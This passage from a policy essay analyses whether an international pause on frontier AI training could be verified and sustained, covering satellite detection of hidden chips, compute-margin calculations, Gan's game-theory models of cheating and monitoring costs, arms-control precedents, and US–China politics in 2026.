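| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus many other businesses |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus millions of other businesses |

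Satellites can look for these signs without anyone's permission. Aircraft can capture more detail but need access to the country's airspace, and electricity records are available only if the utilities cooperate. A cheating government could deny access to both. Other parties would then have to rely on satellites, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Small sites also employ fewer people and leave fewer documents, so human sources become less useful at about the same site size as satellites do.

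The researchers conclude from these estimates that a pause seems enforceable while forbidden training needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The evidence for that number is thin and comes largely from a 2025 test in which Joshua Clymer's software searched satellite images for data centres. The software found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four used only 3.2 MW, so the test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, and satellite detection might work down to roughly 3,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten add that intelligence agencies may have abilities that don't appear in public research.

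The real limit may be higher than 10,000 because chips could be deliberately hidden. The researchers write that nobody could completely rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They use the roughly one million chips unaccounted for as a rough upper bound. They also say they haven't investigated concealment in much depth, so 10,000 is an optimistic figure if a government is determined to cheat.

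Newer chips also raise the limit, because satellites detect heat, not computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, while its power use rose from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. That is roughly 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2023 and 1.1 in 2025. A hidden site that switched to newer chips at this pace could do about 30% more training each year without using more power.

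### The margin from 10,000 hidden chips

Suppose that hidden H100s run at 40% of their rated speed of about 10^15 operations per second. In a year, 10,000 of them supply

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. If the forbidden model needs that much, the compute margin is about 4. If hidden capacity stays constant, the pause then holds for 3.4 years at the low rate of efficiency gains (1.5-fold a year), 1.3 years at the middle rate (threefold) and about seven months at the high rate (tenfold).

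But Grok 4 was already the largest known model in September 2025, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), and companies often keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Fifteen more months of that growth would bring the largest run to about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. This extrapolated figure is probably closer to what a pause beginning now would have to prevent, and it gives a margin of about 30.

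| Largest hidden cluster (H100s) | Compute margin | Years at the low rate | Years at the middle rate | Years at the high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | 19.7 | 7.3 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 14.1 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 8.4 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the forbidden model needed ten times this much compute, each cluster's margin would be the one shown in the row above it. It is quite possible that the model would need that much, because today's largest models may be well below the level that governments want to prevent.

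With 10,000 hidden chips, the pause falls short of ten years at all three rates. For it to last ten years at the low rate, no cheater could have more than about 5,500 H100s, which is slightly below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten trust detection. At the middle rate the limit would be five H100s, and no method of finding data centres could enforce it. A ten-year pause therefore needs slow efficiency gains, a forbidden model that takes far more compute than today's largest, or a combination of the two.

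The same calculation can be applied to Krueger's 99.9%, which would leave 60,000 H100-equivalents missing. If one cheater had all of them, the margin would be about 5, and the pause would hold for 4.1 years at the low rate or 1.5 years at the middle rate. If they were spread among many unconnected owners with no more than 1,000 each, the pause would hold for 14.1 years at the low rate or 5.2 years at the middle rate.

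An H100 works about twice as fast as this calculation assumes if it uses 8-bit arithmetic, a less precise format that Epoch AI believes the major AI companies now commonly use for training. A cheater who managed to train this way would halve the margin and shorten the pause by 1.7 years at the low rate, or by about eight months at the middle one.

The other assumption is that a secret run lasts one year. Epoch AI's model of the longest sensible run is close to this at the middle rate, where it gives about 11 months, but at the low rate it gives about 30 months. A cheater willing to train for that long could start more than two years earlier than the table implies, and finish about nine months earlier than with a one-year run.

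### If more chips reach the cheater

Continued chip production doesn't shorten a pause if inspectors track every new chip. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the search for hidden sites then has to succeed only once, at the beginning. But factories make so many chips that even a very small leak would matter. If the world total grew 3.3-fold in 2025, the industry sold about 14 million H100-equivalents that year. Smugglers who diverted one in 2,800 of them to the same cheater would add 5,000 a year to the hidden cluster.

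The next table starts with 10,000 hidden H100s and a margin of 30. In the first row, hidden capacity grows at the same rate as the world total has been growing, which could happen if a fixed share of all chips kept escaping.

| What happens to hidden capacity | Years at the low rate | Years at the middle rate | Years at the high rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.3-fold a year | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
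| Gains 5,000 H100s a year through smuggling | 5.2 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Stays constant | 8.4 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Shrinks by a fifth each year | 18.7 | 3.9 | 1.6 |

A new manufacturer outside the agreement would probably start with a small output and expand. If its chips all went to one government, hidden capacity could grow faster than in the first row. The other parties might know where the factory was and still be unable to control what it made.

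Spreading the training over several sites would also change the calculation, because the figure of 10,000 is for a single facility and limits hidden capacity only while a training run has to happen in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten say that training methods that need less communication between chips are one of the trends making enforcement harder. Suppose a cheater had 50 sites of 1,000 H100s each, and slow connections between them wasted half of their output. The sites would be equivalent to 25,000 H100s in one place, and the pause would hold for 2.3 years at the middle rate instead of 3.1.

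More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If inspectors had a 5% chance each year of finding any given site, a cheater with one site would probably escape for a long time, but a cheater with 50 would have only an 8% chance of getting through a year without losing one. These numbers are invented, and real discoveries wouldn't be independent, since finding one site would probably lead inspectors to others. Spreading computing power across sites is therefore most dangerous if the sites are so small that inspectors have almost no chance of finding them.

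Consumer graphics cards could also add to the total. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis, along with ordinary processors, and nobody could realistically register every gaming computer. The cards matter little while a forbidden run needs thousands of closely connected H100s, but at the middle rate that requirement might not last a decade.

### What halting chip production would add

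A complete halt to chip production would leave smugglers with only existing chips to divert and keep cheaters from upgrading to more efficient ones. Hidden chips would also wear out without replacements. Epoch AI notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years but the exact lifetime is controversial, so the 20% annual loss in the table's last row is a guess.

The time gained by halting chip production depends on how fast efficiency improves. Compared with a scenario in which 5,000 H100s are smuggled each year, a halt that let hidden capacity shrink by a fifth annually would add more than 13 years at the low rate of improvement, a year and a half at the middle rate and about four months at the high rate. Without limits on research, closing the factories might gain very little time.

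The stage at which governments stop chip production also matters. If ASML stopped selling machines, chipmakers could keep using the ones they have. PauseAI writes that EUV machines have remote kill switches, mostly in case of an invasion of Taiwan, and that in some ways the pause button already exists. But switching the machines off would also stop production of advanced processors for phones and laptops. Stopping the packaging of AI chips would probably do less damage to the rest of the economy. If Krueger's inference-only chips work as intended, they could provide most of the benefit without any closures.

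None of these measures would remove chips that had already gone missing, so an earlier halt would allow a longer pause. If a fixed share of all chips escapes and the total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, delaying the halt by a year would shorten the pause by about 1.1 years at the middle rate and 2.9 years at the low rate. Another year of efficiency gains before the pause began would shorten it by one more year at either rate.

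## Whether governments would keep to the pause

All of these durations, as well as the ten-year estimate, assume that governments want the pause to continue. The limits Krueger names when presenting the October report are technical, and the only political condition is that governments implement the pause properly. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider only what is technically feasible, and write that institutional questions determine whether governments can achieve it in practice.

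### The temptation to cheat

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* say that every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A joint pause relieves that pressure only if each government would notice cheating in time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan models two countries, one six months behind the other, that agree to stop making their AI more capable while they continue safety research. Each can comply or advance in secret, and the outcome for each depends on both choices.

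| What happens | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and gets away with it | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.6 |

Gan chose these values for illustration. They combine the risk of a catastrophe, the cost of development and the benefit of controlling advanced AI. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether or not the other pauses. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although they would get 2.5 each if both paused.

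Monitoring can make cheating less attractive. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets 1.0, the value of a race, instead of the 3.2 it would get undetected. If the chance of catching it is p, cheating is worth 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) on average. This equals 2.5, the value of complying, when p is about 32%.

So inspectors can deter cheating in this model without catching most cheaters. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, and a government might refuse to accept that risk to its security.

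### A shrinking response window

The response window is the time other parties have to act after a breakout begins and before it gives a decisive lead. In Gan's main example, if the follower cheats, the window lasts until it catches up with the leader, whose progress is frozen. At the start of the pause, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its early progress comes from the leader's ideas and it has less left to copy as it gets closer.

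Both countries keep adding chips while they comply. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. After two years of full compliance, the follower is no closer to the leader, but it could catch up in less than half the time it would have needed when the pause began. Inspectors would therefore have to find a secret programme sooner, which costs more.

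| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither would pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

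Cutting the chance of a successful breakout from 68% to 10% would take six times as much monitoring. At Gan's price, this would cost each country about 5.2 even at the start, more than three times its gain from the pause. To be fairly sure of catching cheaters, a government would therefore need much cheaper inspections than those in the model.

The date depends heavily on the inputs.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
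|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The compliant country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never worthwhile |

Gan's pause is planned to last 36 months. Cooperation doesn't fail in month 31.8, because by then too little time remains for a cheater to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. Matched safety research helps because it makes pausing safer, and so more valuable to both sides.

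In the last row, a follower with equal compute that relied on its own research would catch up in 4.4 months. That is too fast for an agreement to begin with monitoring at the baseline price, though one could at least begin at half that price. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore be harder to reach if the two are closer than they look.

A very dangerous race can also make cheating safer, because deterrence works only if the compliant country would restart after discovering a breakout. In Gan's wider scenario, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. When the game uses that figure, the leader would at first rather stay paused and fall behind than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Safety research makes the race less deadly over time, and cooperation becomes workable from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Governments that took the danger most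 seriously would need some other way to punish cheating.

Gan warns that these dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last, and the mechanism behind them seems more reliable than the dates themselves. The model treats each review of the agreement separately, so it leaves out the value of keeping a good relationship for later reviews, which could make cooperation easier. It also leaves out false alarms, which could make cooperation harder. Even when cooperation is worthwhile for both countries, they may still race because each expects the other to.

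### What a freeze on chips would change

Gan's answer is much shorter than ten years mainly because Gan asks when a government would rather cheat than comply, while the compute margin measures when hidden chips could train a forbidden model. Gan also assumes the cheater has a full national research programme whose compute has been growing throughout the pause. A hardwired pause, in which factories make only chips that can't train models, would stop that growth.

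If compute growth is set to zero in Gan's equation for the follower, the response window stays at about 15 months however long the pause lasts. If training chips kept accumulating for the first year of the pause and then stopped, the window would settle at about 10 months. If they stopped after two years, it would settle at about 6.6 months, slightly less than the 6.9 months needed for cooperation at the baseline price.

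A freeze on chips doesn't stop training from becoming more efficient. Gan assumes that complying countries do no research into better AI, but some research would probably continue. If a gain in training efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute, the window shrinks even when nobody adds a chip. The table shows how long the window would stay above 6.9 months at the three rates used earlier. The last column shows the result if governments also remove nine tenths of the training chips on the first day.

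| Yearly efficiency factor | Training chips frozen | Nine tenths of training chips removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.2 years | 11.9 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 10 months | 1.8 years |

These results come from extending an illustrative model well beyond the three years it was built for, so they are useful mainly for comparison. A freeze by itself would keep the pause attractive for ten years only if efficiency improved by no more than about 1.3-fold a year. Removing most of the training chips helps a great deal, which supports Krueger's plan to replace old chips as well as change what factories make.

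That plan would be slow in the same model, because the compliant country would also have given up most of its training chips. Every month it needed to restart would shorten the response window by a month. Governments would need a faster penalty. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) discusses sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure. Both would be far riskier to use against the United States or China than against a small country.

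### Unused compute and the reward for restarting

If chips keep accumulating, restarting becomes more attractive every year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also by Gan, gives an idea of how much by modeling a single lab's progress from AI that can automate the programming in AI research to AI that surpasses top experts in every field. At full speed, with half its compute on research, the lab takes 18 months.

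After a one-year pause the lab has four times as much compute. It could repeat the same 18 months of progress at the old pace with only an eighth of its chips. If it uses half of them again, it finishes sooner. The paper's formula gives these times for pauses at the start of the stretch:

| Length of the pause | Time needed after restarting |
|---|---|
| No pause | 18 months |
| 1 year | 11.2 months |
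| 2 years | 6.5 months |
| 5 years | About 1 month |

The five-year figure can't be taken literally, because training and testing a single model can take months. The paper also leaves out rivals, who would make the problem worse. If compute kept growing during a long pause, a government that secretly restarted training might finish before anyone else noticed, and every government would know that the others could do the same.

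Without a rival, unused compute can reduce the risk. In this model, an early one-year pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the unused compute lets the lab advance faster afterwards and spend less time with each dangerous model. This result depends on the assumption that a given advance is no more dangerous when it happens faster. The AI Futures Project, which the paper cites, worries that compute left idle under an agreement could make progress extremely fast once the agreement ended.

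Each additional year of a pause may also add less safety, while the reward for leaving grows. In the scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A joint pause of 12 months reduces it to 27%, 24 months to 7%, 36 months to 2.3% and 48 months to 1.5%. A government that believed these numbers would have little reason to pause for a fourth year, let alone a tenth.

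The numbers depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. They also assume that the danger ends when either country finishes. If the slower country's AI stays dangerous after that, the risk is still 79% after a 24-month pause. Governments would find a ten-year pause easiest to keep if they agreed with Lifland that the work will take many years and could see that the research was still making progress.

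Some people expect the opposite problem, that nobody would be able to restart. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that heavy investment drives most of today's progress and that markets are easily frightened, so a pause would probably end the boom. *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026) considers the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time low, because people won't forget about something so valuable.

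If investment did collapse, companies would buy fewer chips and less compute would pile up, making the pause easier to keep. If AI is so valuable that people are sure to return to it, governments will also be tempted to end the pause early. Grace's argument seems stronger for a pause of a few years, since the chips, factories and published methods would still exist.

### What two arms control agreements suggest

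The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) limited American and Soviet (later Russian) long-range nuclear weapons. It came into force in 1994 and ran for its full fifteen years, so rivals can keep a closely inspected agreement for more than a decade. A 1989 US assessment of START verification, which Gan cites, separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether cheating would matter strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time.

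Each side kept thousands of warheads under START, so a few dozen hidden ones would hardly have changed the balance, and the other side would have had years to respond. Under an AI pause, one secret training run might matter much more. Inspecting data centres could also expose commercial and military secrets. Gan's monitoring cost doesn't include that loss, although Gan cites Coe and Vaynman (2020), who argue that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can itself threaten a country's security.

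The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is closer in design, because its limits were based on breakout time, but it lasted a much shorter time. The United States withdrew in 2018, under a new president, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Iran began to exceed them the next year.

*AI breakout time* attributes the collapse of the Iran nuclear deal to geopolitical and domestic pressures that had little to do with its design, and argues that China would be an easier partner than Iran. This is a fair defence of using breakout time to set limits, but it is less reassuring about how long a pause would last, because the same pressures would act on an AI pause. The inspections worked, but the United States, which any global pause would need, still ended the agreement. A ten-year pause would have to last through at least two American presidential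 elections.

Unrelated conflicts can do similar damage. In 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START, a successor to the 1991 treaty. A crisis over Taiwan could easily damage an AI pause in the same way, and Taiwan also makes most of the chips.

Governments would be more likely to keep to the pause if leaving were slow and expensive, because a new government that wanted to leave might then have time to change its mind. Leaving would be slow and expensive for a country that had replaced its training chips. Laws and inspectors offer much less protection, because a government can quickly repeal the laws and expel the inspectors.

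One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties. Talks on one of those treaties, START, opened in 1982, and the US and Soviet presidents signed it nine years later.

### Amodei and the case against trying

Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable. Lifland quotes his three reasons, which are that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

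Only the worry about authoritarian states has much to do with feasibility, and its weight depends on how well inspections would work. China wouldn't build advanced AI first if it complied with a pause, but Amodei would be right to refuse one if China could cheat without detection. The evidence on hidden chips suggests that inspectors could probably prevent the largest violations early in a pause, but would be less likely to succeed each year unless governments also slowed research.

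Amodei is confident that companies can build AI safely, and this is where he and Lifland disagree most. Lifland reads him as implying that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small, but thinks reducing the risk that far would take much longer than the American lead allows. If Lifland is right, an international agreement is necessary, but it may not be feasible.

### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

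Lifland argues that a US pause before any deal would buy time and show China that the Americans were serious. One objection is that China would overtake the United States. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

Gan's model gives this reply some support. In the model, a leader that pauses alone stays ahead for 12 months instead of six, because the follower runs out of things to copy. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's own judgments, so the model shows that the argument is consistent but doesn't independently confirm it.

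Twelve months is also very little time for a negotiation of this size. Even the Iran deal took about twenty months to complete after an interim agreement. China would gain on the United States every month that talks continued, which would give it a reason to delay. An agreement signed late would be between near equals, and in Gan's model those agreements are the hardest to keep. Cooperation between equals stops being worthwhile in month 12.4 if a year's lead is enough to be decisive, and it never starts if six months is enough.

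The United States could lengthen its lead by protecting its secrets better. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader extends the longest safe American pause from 12 months to about 15. A pause that began with a serious effort to prevent theft would therefore have better prospects than one that relied on goodwill, though three more months wouldn't change the negotiation much.

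### Hendrycks, Hodak and the cost of enforcement

According to Constantin, Dan Hendrycks told the DealBook panel that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that AI companies had blocked them for years, so governments now needed "a more blunt intervention". He thinks the 2026 midterm elections showed how strongly voters feel about AI, and that politicians in Washington can now discuss a pause openly. During a pause on the biggest training runs, companies could make their existing models more reliable and secure, and help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

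An indefinite pause has a political advantage over one with a fixed term, because nobody has to win a vote to renew it. But under a fixed term, a compliant country knows that its exposure to a secret advance can't last beyond the end date. Gan suggests that a longer agreement might need inspections that get faster over time, or an earlier scheduled restart. Governments could combine these ideas by making the pause indefinite and requiring regular reviews of whether the inspections were still good enough.

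Max Hodak objects that enforcement would need a surveillance state. The objection is weak if governments inspect only the biggest training runs, because those inspections would hardly affect ordinary people. It becomes stronger once efficiency gains force governments to inspect much smaller sites.

Hendrycks's answer to Hodak holds for the first few years of a pause, but it may not hold for a decade, because voters who accept inspectors at a handful of data centres may not accept them at universities and small businesses. Slowing research into efficiency would delay the need for these wider inspections, but it would require its own intrusions, such as reviews of what researchers are working on.

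### Where governments and voters stood in late 2026

Neither of the two governments that matter most was close to agreeing to a pause. In September, President Trump resisted the industry's calls for a slowdown and attacked Anthropic (Kahn, 2026, *Push for AI regulation mounts*). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that the White House didn't want to lose the American lead over China. It also named the profit motive as an obstacle, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for share offerings that could break records. OpenAI said it would hold off on its offering for the year while it worked on safety.

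China was suspicious as well. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China had called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its share offering, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, days before it called for a pause in June. The timing is weak evidence of a motive, but if officials in Beijing believe that American companies want a pause for commercial reasons, they will be slower to accept one and more likely to suspect cheating.

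Public opinion was more favourable. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. This could help start a pause and would make quitting one unpopular. It is less clear that voters would stay interested for ten years, especially if the pause worked and nothing alarming happened.

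Political will could also last longer than planned, since governments often leave restrictions in place once they exist. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an older forum post, gives a 10% to 50% chance that legal limits with no fixed end date will delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. That is one person's judgment, and such a delay needn't come from a single global agreement.

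The two governments could do some of the preparation without committing to a pause. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid progress and to prepare verification measures. Gan's date is most sensitive to the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute, so cheaper and better-tested inspections could lengthen a later pause even if the talks produced nothing else.
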